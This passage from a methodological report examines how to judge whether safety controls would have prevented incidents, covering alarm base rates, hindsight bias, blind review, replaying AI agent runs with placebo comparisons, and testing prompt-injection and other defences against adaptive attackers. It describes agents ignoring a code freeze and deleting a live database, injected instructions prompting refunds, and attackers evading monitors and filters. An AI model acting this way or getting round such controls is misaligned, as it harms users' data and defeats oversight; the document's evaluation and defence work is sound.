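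The log came only with a premium licence, which few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The licence alone would not have been enough, because the log was very large, few organisations analysed it in detail, and smaller organisations would have struggled to do so. The Commerce Department, which lacked the licence, learned of its own breach from Microsoft on 23 June, 17 days after the hackers first got in.

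CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, imitated the hackers' method of extracting email and concluded that the hackers could not have avoided leaving traces in the log. We can therefore be confident that the log would have contained evidence of the intrusion at Commerce. But the claim that the log would have exposed the intrusion also depends on whether Commerce would have paid for the log, written a suitable rule and investigated the alarm, which is much less certain.

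The State Department's alarm detected the intrusion but did not prevent it. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 of the department's emails, and Microsoft took more than a week to shut them out after the department called.

The Cyber Safety Review Board also claims that the stolen key, issued in 2016, would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had continued to replace its keys manually, finished automating their replacement, or set up alerts for ageing keys. Replacing the key would have removed it directly, but an alert would only have told someone that it was old, and that person would still have had to act. Microsoft had stopped manual replacement in 2021 after a major outage linked to the process, and had also postponed retiring this key, which it had planned to do in March 2021. The claim about alerts is therefore weaker than the other two, although the Board expresses all three with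 the same certainty. It is more cautious about a system for detecting forged login tokens, which it says "likely could" have stopped or detected the intrusion.

### How much an alarm is worth

Even an accurate alarm is usually wrong if the harm it looks for is rare. Suppose that a rule for monitoring AI agents fires in 95 per cent of harmful sessions and 1 per cent of harmless ones, and that one session in 100,000 is harmful. Ten million sessions would then produce these alarms:

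| Sessions | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

Only 95 of the 100,094 alarms are true, or about one in 1,050. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff will spend about 175 hours for every harmful session they find. Detecting all the harmful sessions instead of 95 per cent would hardly help, since about one alarm in 1,000 would then be true. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would make about one alarm in 106 true.

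After an incident, a reviewer knows that the alarm was true, but the person on duty knew only that about one such alarm in 1,050 was. Dismissing it may still have been a mistake, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify a check. Under the Learned Hand formula from the drawbridge case, a check that costs $20 is worthwhile if checking a true alarm would avert a loss of more than about $21,000. A theft on the scale of Target's would easily pass that test if the check was likely to reveal the attack in time to stop it.

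If two rules with the same error rates both fire on a session, and their errors are independent, the chance that the session is harmful rises from one in 1,050 with one alarm to about one in 12. Errors are seldom fully independent, since an unusual but harmless program may trigger both rules, so the true chance would be lower. Target had warnings from two products about the same server within a few days, so a reviewer should ask whether anyone there could see both warnings together, as well as why staff dismissed a generic alert.

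False alarms also interrupt useful work when a control blocks actions or changes an agent's behaviour. In the AgentGuard experiment, Dai and Wang had reviewers judge how the guardrails affected each of 300 runs by a coding agent. The guardrails prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs but led the agent to leave harmless work undone in 55. They did both in 29 runs.

The balance could be much worse in ordinary use, because every task in the experiment contained a planted problem. Suppose one session in 100,000 contains such a problem, and the guardrails prevent harm in 43 per cent of those, as in the experiment. If they also disrupted 1 per cent of the other sessions, they would disrupt about 2,300 ordinary sessions for each harm they prevented. The 1 per cent is invented, since an experiment with a problem in every task can't show how often the guardrails disrupt trouble-free work. A reviewer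 needs the real rate to judge whether customers would leave the control on.

AgentGuard's guardrails are also only instructions, which an agent may disregard as Replit's agent disregarded the code freeze.

### Reconstructing what people knew

To estimate whether someone would have acted on a warning, a reviewer needs to know what that person could see at the time. A dated timeline helps if it separates that information from what investigators established later. The timeline below uses the dates in the Senate Commerce Committee's report on the Target breach.

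| Date in 2013 | What investigators later established | What Target's staff could see |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | The attackers entered the network | No known alert |
| 15–28 November | They tested malware on a few tills | A Symantec warning about a server, around 28 November |
| 30 November | They had infected most tills and installed the program for sending data out | A FireEye alert |
| 2–3 December | Card data began to leave the network | More FireEye alerts |
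| 12 December | Data had been leaving for ten days | A warning from the Justice Department |

Even the right-hand column is misleading on its own, because it leaves out everything else staff had to deal with on those days. The reviewer should retrieve the full log of alerts for 30 November and check how staff normally handled alerts with the same name and severity. If the log no longer exists, a typical week from the same period is a reasonable substitute.

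The next step is to work out the cost of acting on every alert that looked as serious as this one, since nobody in Target's position could have known which alert would turn out to matter. If there were 300 similar alerts a day and each took half an hour to investigate, the work would take about 19 full-time analysts. A large retailer might well have decided that this was worth the money, but the claim would then be that FireEye and about 19 more analysts would have prevented the theft.

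Safety practice at similar sites can show what was foreseeable. The National Academies' *Post-Incident Retrospective Process Assessment* advises investigators of chemical plant accidents to examine safety analyses from similar plants. They should suspect that hindsight is making the chain of events look obvious if those analyses also failed to anticipate it, but hindsight bias is less of a worry if the analyses did.

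This comparison supports criticism of Microsoft more than criticism of Target's decision to turn off automatic deletion. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, all the other major cloud providers had worked to protect their systems against key theft after earlier attacks. Most FireEye customers, however, apparently made the same choice as Target. A common practice can still be unreasonable, because a whole industry can neglect a known danger.

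An organisation's own risk assessment from before the incident is useful too, but it may err in the opposite direction. The National Academies warn that such assessments can assume that safety equipment will not fail, staff will carry out emergency procedures effectively and everyone at risk will receive a warning. Plants also come to differ from their original designs. An assessment of Equifax that counted the inspection device as a working safeguard would have been wrong for months before the attack. Maintenance records are better evidence of whether a control would have been running.

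### Hiding the outcome from the reviewers

A reviewer who knows that an alarm was true cannot easily judge whether other people would have believed it. As the drawbridge experiment showed, telling people to disregard the outcome does not reliably help. A better method is to mix the evidence with evidence from uneventful cases and give it all to people who do not know the outcome.

*Interval cancers* are diagnosed between routine screenings, after the last screening found nothing. Radiologists investigate them by going back to the earlier mammogram to decide whether the cancer was already visible. The review article *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* describes a pilot study in which radiologists who knew that the images came from women with interval cancers classed them as positive more often than radiologists who came across the same images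 during routine work.

Later studies use several versions of the method. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, three radiologists examined the images of interval cancers mixed with 90 normal ones. In *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, five radiologists first reviewed the screening images without knowing the outcomes, then discussed them with the later images and laboratory results available. Of 110 screenings that had found nothing in women later diagnosed with cancer, 53 showed nothing suspicious to any of the five in the blind review. The researchers counted those 53 as correct negatives and did not reopen them, so hindsight could not change those verdicts.

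A reviewer of a safety control can adapt this procedure:

1. Collect the incident's records up to the moment of the alarm, and remove everything that happened afterwards.
2. Add records of similar alarms that led to nothing, in a proportion as close as practical to that of ordinary work.
3. Remove names and other details that would identify a well-known incident.
4. Give the records to people who do the job, with the time and tools they would normally have, and ask what they would do about each alarm.
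5. Record their answers before revealing any outcomes.

Suppose 12 of 20 analysts would have investigated the alarm from the incident, and that on average they would have investigated a quarter of the other alarms. The estimate for "acted on" is then 60 per cent, although with only 20 analysts the true figure could plausibly be from about 36 to 81 per cent. Under the rule described earlier, investigating a quarter of the other alarms would mean about 440 needless investigations for every harmful session the analysts caught. If they had investigated every alarm, the result would show that they were cautious, but not that they could tell the incident's alarm from the others.

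The method probably overestimates how often people act, because participants in an exercise tend to be more alert than someone at the end of a night shift. The pilot study avoided this problem by putting the images into routine work. A company can similarly insert an occasional realistic test alarm into the normal queue and count how many staff investigate. Blind review is also difficult for famous cases, since almost any software engineer would recognise the Replit deletion even without the names.

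### Writing down reasons for other outcomes

If every suitable reviewer already knows the outcome, they can write down reasons why events might have gone differently. Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988) tested this with 194 neuropsychologists in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*. Some read a patient's history and estimated the probability of each of three diagnoses. Others were told that one of the diagnoses was correct and gave the probabilities they would have estimated without being told. Some participants in each group also wrote one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. Among those who were told the answer, fewer showed hindsight bias if they had written reasons.

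This result is encouraging because the participants were specialists working on a problem from their own field, and the task was short enough to add to any review. However, the bias only became less common; it did not disappear. The experiment was about diagnoses, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people would have acted on an alarm.

Before estimating any probabilities, reviewers of a prevention claim could write one reason why each condition might have held and one why it might have failed. For the FireEye alert, they might expect staff to act because a second product had flagged the same server, or to ignore it because it had a generic name and probably arrived among hundreds of others. Reviewers may still give a high probability, but they will have considered the people who had to respond as well as the software.

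## Replaying the incident with and without the control

A *replay* reruns a reconstructed incident with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. Developers can sometimes do this with an AI agent by putting the same agent back in the same situation. This is a more direct test than is available for a person, where a reviewer has to estimate whether they would have acted on a warning by asking other people.

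Reading the transcript is a poor substitute for replaying the incident. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that receives a message with planted instructions to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. The mistake is the decision, although it looks like the refund command that carries it out one step later. On Who&When, a test set of failed agent runs, the best method the paper cites found the decisive step only about 14 per cent of the time.

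### The procedure

To test a control, a reviewer would take these steps:

1. Choose the moment at which the control starts, and define the harm.
2. Restore the files, databases and messages to their state just before that moment, and check them against the record.
3. Switch the control on and change nothing else.
4. Let the same agent, with the same model and settings, continue until it finishes or reaches a fixed limit.
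5. Repeat this several times and count the replays that end without harm.
6. Do the same number of *placebo replays*, which start from the same moment with nothing changed.
7. Subtract the placebo result from the result with the control.

In words, the formula is:

effect of the control = share of replays without harm, control on − share of placebo replays without harm

In symbols, let k be the number of replays of each kind. Let Yⱼ be 1 if replay j with the control ends without harm and 0 if it does not, and let Pⱼ be the same for the placebo replays:

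effect = (Y₁ + … + Yₖ)/k − (P₁ + … + Pₖ)/k

Suppose 17 of 20 replays with the control end without harm, compared with 6 of 20 placebo replays. The estimated effect is 85 − 30 = 55 percentage points, although with so few replays the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 25 to 73 points. The harm rates are 70 per cent without the control and 15 per cent with it, so the lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 − 15/70, or about 79 per cent. The two groups of replays differ only in the control, which makes them far more comparable than companies that did and did not buy it.

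### Why failures vanish on a second try

Language models choose their words partly at random. Developers can set the "temperature", which controls this randomness, to zero, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that results still varied between identical runs. Rounding in the hardware and the way a server groups requests can change an answer.

In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents working on web tasks, all at temperature zero. When they restarted the task from the beginning, the same failure occurred 68 per cent of the time. When they fed the recorded results back to the agents up to the point of failure and then let them act freely, this rose to 81 per cent. Restarting without giving the agents any advice "repaired" 6.9 per cent of the failures within three attempts. Of 54 runs that had originally succeeded, 39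 also failed at least once in three reruns.

One of these repairs did not fix the original failure. The agents were asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but they could not extract the weather records. On a rerun they gave the accepted answer, 30 per cent, but reported relying on general historical patterns.

Replaying a failed run without the correction, as a placebo, can produce all of the apparent benefit. *MASIF* (2026) compared replays that corrected a faulty step with replays that left it unchanged. In one set-up using maths problems, 42.1 per cent of the failed runs succeeded when replayed with the step unchanged, and correcting it had no clear additional benefit. Anyone who tested only the correction would have credited it with rescuing about two in five failed runs.

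### ReplayRCA: 62 failures and 13 models

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used placebo replays to score how well AI models repair agents' failures. Small language models worked in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where they paid compensation for late deliveries and handled product recalls. A program checked the final state of the accounts, so no person or model had to judge the result.

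Thirteen models then diagnosed the failures, including two that had produced some of the failed runs. Each model read the full record of a failed run, knowing that it had failed, and chose one step and an action to replace the one taken there. Canale and Soulis restored the simulation to the moment before that step and checked that every earlier observation was identical. They ran it five times with the replacement action, letting the original agent continue from there, and then ran five placebo replays from the same step.

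The best diagnoser, xAI's Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points above placebo, with a plausible range of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 raised it the least, by 32.3 points. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so the ranking is unreliable. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model.

Canale and Soulis selected failures that rarely resolved themselves on replay. The agent succeeded an average of 3.5 per cent of the time when restarted from just before its first irreversible action. When they replayed the agent's own action at a random step, however, it succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. The different starting points probably explain much of the gap, since an agent that restarts early may read a document it previously missed. A placebo replay therefore has to start at the same step as the replay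 it is compared with.

In one failed run, an agent paid a customer several refunds for late deliveries, sent an email and finished. The checking program flagged only the email, which was missing or incomplete. Nine diagnosers rewrote the email, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five replays, compared with one of five for the placebo. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The change looks plausible in a task with many rules about thresholds and caps, but the agent then failed all five replays. It succeeded in three of five when replayed from the same step with nothing changed, so the change lowered the success rate by 60 percentage points.

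With only five replays of each kind, three successes against none could easily be chance, but that is unlikely here because the program had accepted the original refund and the agent could not take back the wrong one. Without the placebo for comparison, the correction's zero successes would have made it look useless rather than harmful.

A model that had read the whole record made each correction for one failure, so the corrections have the same advantage as a control designed after the incident. The 51.3 points therefore don't estimate how much harm a control would prevent.

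### Explaining a failure and preventing one

Canale and Soulis also tested five models as live supervisors. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervisor received the run so far, but not its outcome, and could let the action proceed or replace it. It could intervene only once. The test mixed the 62 failures with 25 successful runs. Four of the five models had also diagnosed the same 62 failures, so their scores on those failures can be compared across the two roles.

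| Model | Told the run had failed | Watching live | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 | 0.002 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 | 0.452 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 | 0.609 |

The scores are in points above placebo, and rounding explains the small discrepancy in the first row. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol lost about a third of its score when it had to act live. The other three models showed no significant gap, although with only 62 failures the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one.

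The two tasks differ in several ways, so GPT-6.1 Sol's 14.5-point gap is not a direct measure of its hindsight bias. The diagnoser knew that the run had failed, saw everything that happened afterwards and could choose any step. The supervisor had none of these advantages, and had to use its only intervention without knowing whether a better moment would come. The wider choice of steps probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because 90 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's valid diagnoses named a step at which a supervisor could also have acted, and those diagnoses scored 48.2.

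GPT-6.1 Sol's difficulty as a supervisor was apparently timing. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and only 3 of the 25 successful ones, so it usually detected trouble. But it tended to intervene early, and 81 per cent of its interventions in failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. The agent could read the document and still make the same mistake later.

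Later events also contain real information beyond the fact that a run failed. *Last Step Matters* (2026) had a monitor predict failure without learning the outcome. Halfway through a run, it rated a failing run as riskier than a successful one 68 per cent of the time, rising to 81 per cent by the end. Guessing would give 50 per cent. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found that a model used as a judge ranked an agent's actions differently as it saw more of the run. In a task that involved heating a mug, seeing the whole run helped the judge recognise which earlier steps had made the heating possible.

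The comparison shows that a good score on finished transcripts is weak evidence that a monitor would have prevented the harm. A reviewer should instead give the monitor the incident step by step, and mix in runs that ended well. The comparison does not show that telling a model the outcome makes its judgments worse. To isolate that effect, researchers would have to give a model the same record with and without the statement that the run failed, and offer it the same choice of steps.

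### What a replay can miss

A replay can be no more reliable than the record it is based on. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored a small set of existing agent records and found that none contained enough information to support a replay under changed conditions.

A snapshot can look complete and still omit information that affects the replay. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored 24 saved states of a simulation in which tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The snapshots had not saved the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed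 every difference. A reviewer therefore has to compare copies with the original run as well as with one another. The final scores never changed in this test, so such differences do not always matter.

How faithful a replay seems also depends on what the reviewer compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed runs in a simulated set of everyday apps. Under the declared settings, 42 matched on printed text, database changes and test results. Resetting the random numbers before every step raised this to 68. If printed text is ignored, the figures are 66 and 70, so most of the mismatches concerned wording such as the expiry details of login tokens. But in one case, two reconstructions passed all three checks even though an older login token still gave access after a logout in only one of them. That difference would matter for a control on permissions.

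The environment may also have changed since the original run. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's server refused a request that it had originally answered. *Lost in Recovery* (2026), which replays agents that operate a computer screen, reports that small timing differences can make a replay drift from the saved run, and it excludes cases where replay fails. Excluding them is reasonable for studying recovery, but a reviewer of a control should count them as unknown, because incidents that are hard to replay may also be hard to prevent.

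People's responses are even harder to reproduce. A replay of the Replit incident can't show what Lemkin would have typed after seeing an error message, just as a computer reconstruction of a car crash has to assume how the driver would have responded to a warning. A replay also normally keeps an attacker's message fixed, although a real attacker could rewrite it.

Replay works best on failures that happen reliably, and such failures may be unusual. Canale and Soulis began with 124 suitable failures and ran each task twice more. Only 78 tasks ended in failure at least two times out of three, and 62 of those passed the later check. When they looked for repeatable failures by a stronger agent, 210 first attempts produced three candidates, and the agent usually succeeded at all three on replay. As agents improve, more incidents may be rare slips like these. Most placebo replays would then end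 without harm, leaving little for a control to improve.

### When exact replay is impossible

A team that has only a record of the agent's commands can still run them against the control. *Chronicle* (2026) describes a tool that plays back the recorded parts of an incident while running chosen parts with new code. Unless the agent also runs again, such a test can show that a control blocks the recorded command, but not what the agent would have tried next.

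Another option is to reconstruct the incident from public reports. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) includes 108 such reconstructions, each with a fictional setting and synthetic data. Nearly all have a matched version that aims to remove only the supposed cause. Five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33 per cent of sessions with the supposed cause and in at most 1 per cent of sessions without it.

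In their version of the Replit incident, the project's tests use the live database, so an agent that runs the tests to check its work wipes 1,206 records. The models wiped the records in about half of the sessions. In the matched version, where the tests use a temporary database, the records survived all 15 sessions. This was almost guaranteed, because the researchers check beforehand that even a reckless agent cannot cause the harm in that version. The deletion rate when agents could delete the data is more informative. It varied greatly between models, and one of the five, GPT-5.6-luna, deleted nothing in 60 further sessions.

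A control that works by adding text should be compared with a placebo that also adds text. Wang, Alam and colleagues attached a note to each tool's output in rebuilt incidents where the models had often caused harm. A note that named the danger and its consequence reduced harm to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and to at most 62 per cent of sessions for the other models. A note of the same length that did not mention the danger left harm at 83 to 98 per cent. The benefit therefore came from the warning's content rather than from the interruption.

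Whoever reports a rebuild should state which details they guessed, which model they used, and how many replays of each kind they ran. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also propose that researchers report how closely the restored run matched the original. For models that run on a provider's servers, exact agreement may be unattainable, so they suggest showing that results match on average within a margin set beforehand. A fair report of the Replit rebuild might read:

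The public record does not include the full sequence of events, so we assumed that the agent deleted the data by running the project's tests. We used five current models in place of the original agent. With a shared database, they deleted the data in about half of the sessions. With a separate database, they deleted nothing in 15 sessions, which the design nearly guarantees. One model deleted nothing in 60 further sessions with a shared database, so its true deletion rate is probably below about 6 per cent. We cannot estimate how likely the deletion was in July 2025.

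A rebuild of an incident cannot measure what a control adds if the harm does not recur in the rebuild. None of the models that Wang, Alam and colleagues tried, including older ones, reproduced EchoLeak. Any filter added to that rebuild would show no benefit, however well it might have protected Copilot in early 2025. The verdict for a filter tested only on this rebuild should be "insufficient evidence", which Solozobov's scoring method allows.

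## Testing against an attacker who knows about the control

A replay uses the attacker's original message, so it tests the control with an attack written for a system that lacked it. This makes it a *static test*, one that uses a fixed set of known attacks or incidents. Repeating it would not reveal what an *adaptive attacker*, someone who knows about the control and changes methods in response, could do.

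### Two ways in

Suppose an attacker can get into a system by path A, which works 60 per cent of the time, or path B, which works 50 per cent of the time. The attacker chooses path A, so that is the path in the incident report. The system's owners then add a control that cuts the success rate on path A to 5 per cent and has no effect on path B. A replay of the incident gives:

reduction in replay = 1 − 5%/60% ≈ 92%

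But an attacker who knows about the control will switch to path B, which still works half the time:

reduction after the switch = 1 − 50%/60% ≈ 17%

The replay result depends on how well the control blocks path A, but protection against this attacker depends on how well path B works. Even if the control blocked path A completely, the reduction after the attacker switched to path B would still be 17 per cent.

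Some attackers will not switch. If half of them do and the rest persist with path A, the average success rate is 27.5 per cent, a reduction of 54 per cent. The reduction therefore depends heavily on the share who switch, which a replay does not measure.

Replays can also make a useful control look worthless. Another control might cut the attacker's success rate on path B to 5 per cent and leave path A alone. It would have no effect in a replay of this incident, because the attacker never used path B. But once path A is blocked, adding this control would cut the attacker's best success rate from 50 to 5 per cent. A team that adopted only controls that did well in replays would never adopt it.

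Attackers can also try more than once. With a 5 per cent chance on each attempt, and attempts that succeed or fail independently, 18 attempts are enough to restore the original success rate on path A:

1 − 0.95¹⁸ ≈ 60%

The control would then only slow the attacker down, unless the failed attempts alert someone.

As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a million random tests of a system that fails one time in a billion have less than a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing a failure. Such a system may be safe enough if only accidents can trigger the failure, but an attacker can look for the input that causes it and then use that input every time.

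### How published defences have fared

Cryptographers have long assumed that the attacker knows how a defence works, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 writing on military ciphers. The defender may keep a small secret, such as a key. Carlini and colleagues add that the secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and that attackers should not be able to work it out by using the system.

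Researchers on image recognition learned how much this assumption matters when many of their proposed defences failed. A program that classifies images can mislabel one after changes too small for a person to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting such altered images and evaded all ten. Two of the detectors caught about 98 per cent of altered images of handwritten digits when the attacker did not know about the detector, but every attack succeeded when the attacker did know, with only slightly larger changes to the images.

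The next year, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. Seven made the usual attack methods fail without making the classifier much harder to fool. The researchers completely defeated six of these and partly defeated the other. The designers of one defence had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". In their own tests, the classifier had identified 32.8 per cent of attacked images correctly, and Athalye and colleagues reduced this to zero.

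The claims for the remaining two defences, which both trained the classifier on altered images, held up. With the better one, the classifier identified 47 per cent of attacked images correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this kind of training still works against adaptive attackers, although it scales poorly to large models and does not carry over to other kinds of attack.

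By 2020 nearly all designers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, compared with almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all 13 of the recent defences they chose, almost all of which had passed their designers' own adaptive tests. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers'. Designers had often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The designers of 12 of the defences accepted the results, and those of the 13th did not reply.

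In these three studies, 30 of 32 defences failed at least partly, which shows that a designer's report of a successful test is weak evidence, even if the test was adaptive. The results can't be used to estimate how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas. Other fields have been slower to adopt adaptive tests. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. The designers had almost never tested these defences against attackers who knew about them.

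The pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences, most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. In the original tests, the reported success rates were near zero for most of the defences.

The most relevant results for EchoLeak concern prompt injection. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences on two small language models. The static test used ready-made attacks, while in the adaptive test automated attackers observed how the defended agent behaved and revised their text. On one model, the best attack on each defence succeeded on average 21.7 per cent of the time in the static test and 41.8 per cent in the adaptive test. On the other model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher in the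 adaptive test. Some defences with low attack success rates in the static test had rates of up to 50 per cent in the adaptive test.

The two tests used different samples, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap. The static rates come from 420 cases, while the adaptive rates come from a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running every adaptive attack on every case would have cost too much. Suppose a defence let through 5 per cent of the static attacks, or 21 of 420. If all 21 cases were in the subset, the static success rate there would be 52.5 per cent (21 of 40) without any adaptation. That much overlap is unlikely, since He and colleagues rebuilt the subset for each language model and not for each defence, but a fair comparison would run both kinds of attack on the same 40 cases. With so few cases, the true rate behind the 50 per cent figure could also plausibly be anywhere from about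 34 to 66 per cent.

He and colleagues also built their own defence, which kept the success rate of each of six adaptive attacks below 10 per cent. The result is promising, but it comes from the designers' own adaptive test, the kind of evidence that did not hold up in 2020, so someone else now needs to try to break the defence.

### What a fair test specifies

Before an adaptive test begins, the reviewer should write down when the testing will end and what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. Security researchers call these assumptions a *threat model*. The table gives an invented example for a filter that screens emails before an AI assistant reads them.

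| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the assistant send a planted secret to an address outside the company |
| Knowledge | Everything about the filter, including a working copy |
| Capabilities | Can send the user any email, but cannot log in or alter the software |
| Budget | Four skilled testers for six weeks, plus a fixed amount of automated search |
| Stopping rule | Stop when the budget runs out, then report whether the last doubling of effort found new successes |

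The attacker's goal and capabilities determine which successes count. If a tester gets the secret by stealing the user's password, the filter has not failed, because its designers never claimed it would prevent that. The customer would still want to know about the theft, so the report should mention it separately. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates under different threat models are not comparable. For example, making an assistant leak one particular file is harder than making it leak anything at all.

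Replaying a past incident makes the weakest assumption about what the attacker knows, because the recorded attacker had never encountered the control. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner included attackers who were unaware of the detectors being tested, to show that some detectors failed even against them. Carlini and colleagues later discouraged others from citing that paper to justify tests with unaware attackers, and called resistance to such attackers a bare minimum.

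The attack budget used in the test is more open to disagreement. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second, and Nasr and colleagues take a similar view of a defence that a cluster of ordinary processors could break in a day. That standard is sensible for judging whether a defence is sound in principle. But a prevention claim is about what particular attackers would have done, so a limited budget is reasonable if it at least matches theirs and the report states it.

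Testers who fix the number of attempts in advance can stop too early. Suppose they break 6 of 40 cases with 1,000 attempts on each, and 11 of 40 with 2,000. The success rate has risen from 15 to 27.5 per cent and may well rise further, so neither figure is a reliable limit on what an attacker could achieve. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that doubling the effort no longer raises the success rate.

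The results should show whether *any* attack succeeded in each case. If two attacks each work in a different half of the cases, each has a success rate of 50 per cent, but an attacker who can choose between them always succeeds. The testers should also attack the system without the control, again using the best attack they can find. In the example with two paths, this comparison gives 60 per cent without the control and 50 per cent with it, which is the correct reduction of 17 per cent.

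Finally, the test has to check that the system still does its job, because a filter that deletes every email would defeat every attack. He and colleagues also measured how often the agent completed the user's task, during attacks and in normal use.

### What a failed attack proves

One successful attack within the threat model is enough to refute a claim that the control cannot be beaten. A failed attack proves much less, because the attack itself may be at fault. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compared different software versions of the same attacks on image classifiers, scoring each version by how close it came to the best results that any attack had achieved. One attack scored 90.9 per cent in one software library and 26 per cent in another. A team using the weaker version could easily overestimate its defence.

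Testers can check whether an attack is strong enough to test a new control by first running it with the control switched off, and then against a similar control that others have already broken. If the attack fails in either test, its failure against the new control is not evidence that the control works.

If a competent attack fails in all 40 cases, and those cases are a random sample, its true success rate could still be as high as about 7 per cent. That limit applies only to the attack the testers used, not to methods invented later. As with a frozen control, any change to the design means starting the test again.

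A report that testers failed to get past a control is most useful when it describes who tried, what they knew, how long they spent and what they attempted. Readers learn more from "Four experienced testers with a copy of the filter found no way past it in six weeks" than from "The filter resisted all attacks", which doesn't show whether the attacks were any good.

### Attackers with limits

Testing a control against an attacker with full knowledge and plenty of time is a demanding standard, and many real attackers have neither. Evidence from terrorism and ordinary crime indicates how often people switch to something else when a control blocks their usual method.

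American airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) analysed quarterly data on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988 and found that the detectors reduced hijackings but increased other hostage-taking and assassinations. *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* (Sandler, 2003) gives the estimates as 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, almost 12 more hostage incidents of other kinds and 7 more assassinations.

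Someone reviewing a 1972 hijacking might have concluded, perhaps correctly, that a metal detector at the gate would have stopped it. But the review would not have revealed the kidnappings that followed. Kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings did, according to *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023). Hijackers also learned to use weapons that the detectors missed.

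The evidence for this switch is weaker than the exact figures suggest. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found only seven moderately rigorous evaluations among more than 20,000 studies of terrorism. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, summarises their combined result from five studies of airport security as about 6 fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per period, with no statistically significant effect on the total. Four of the five studies used data from the same two decades, so they don't independently confirm one another. The lack of a significant effect on the total also doesn't prove that the increase in other attacks cancelled out the fall in hijackings.

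Whether attackers switch tactics probably depends on what they want. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that hijackings and other hostage-taking can both bring ransom, prisoner releases and publicity, so a group that wants these can substitute one for the other. Someone who hijacks a plane to reach Cuba can't get there by kidnapping a diplomat. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, studied hijackers with different motives and found that new attempts became less likely once airports had metal detectors and police at checkpoints.

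Criminologists call it *displacement* when crime moves elsewhere or changes form in response to a preventive measure. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make particular crimes harder or riskier. They concluded that displacement is the exception and, when it occurs, is usually smaller than the benefit. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent of 574 checks and signs of the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the measure's direct reach, in 27 per cent.

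Reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" displacement, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, so the 26 per cent is not the share of criminals who switched. *Appendix A* recommends using the numbers only as a general guide. Evaluators can also miss crime that moves somewhere they do not look. However, *Displacement of Crime and Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

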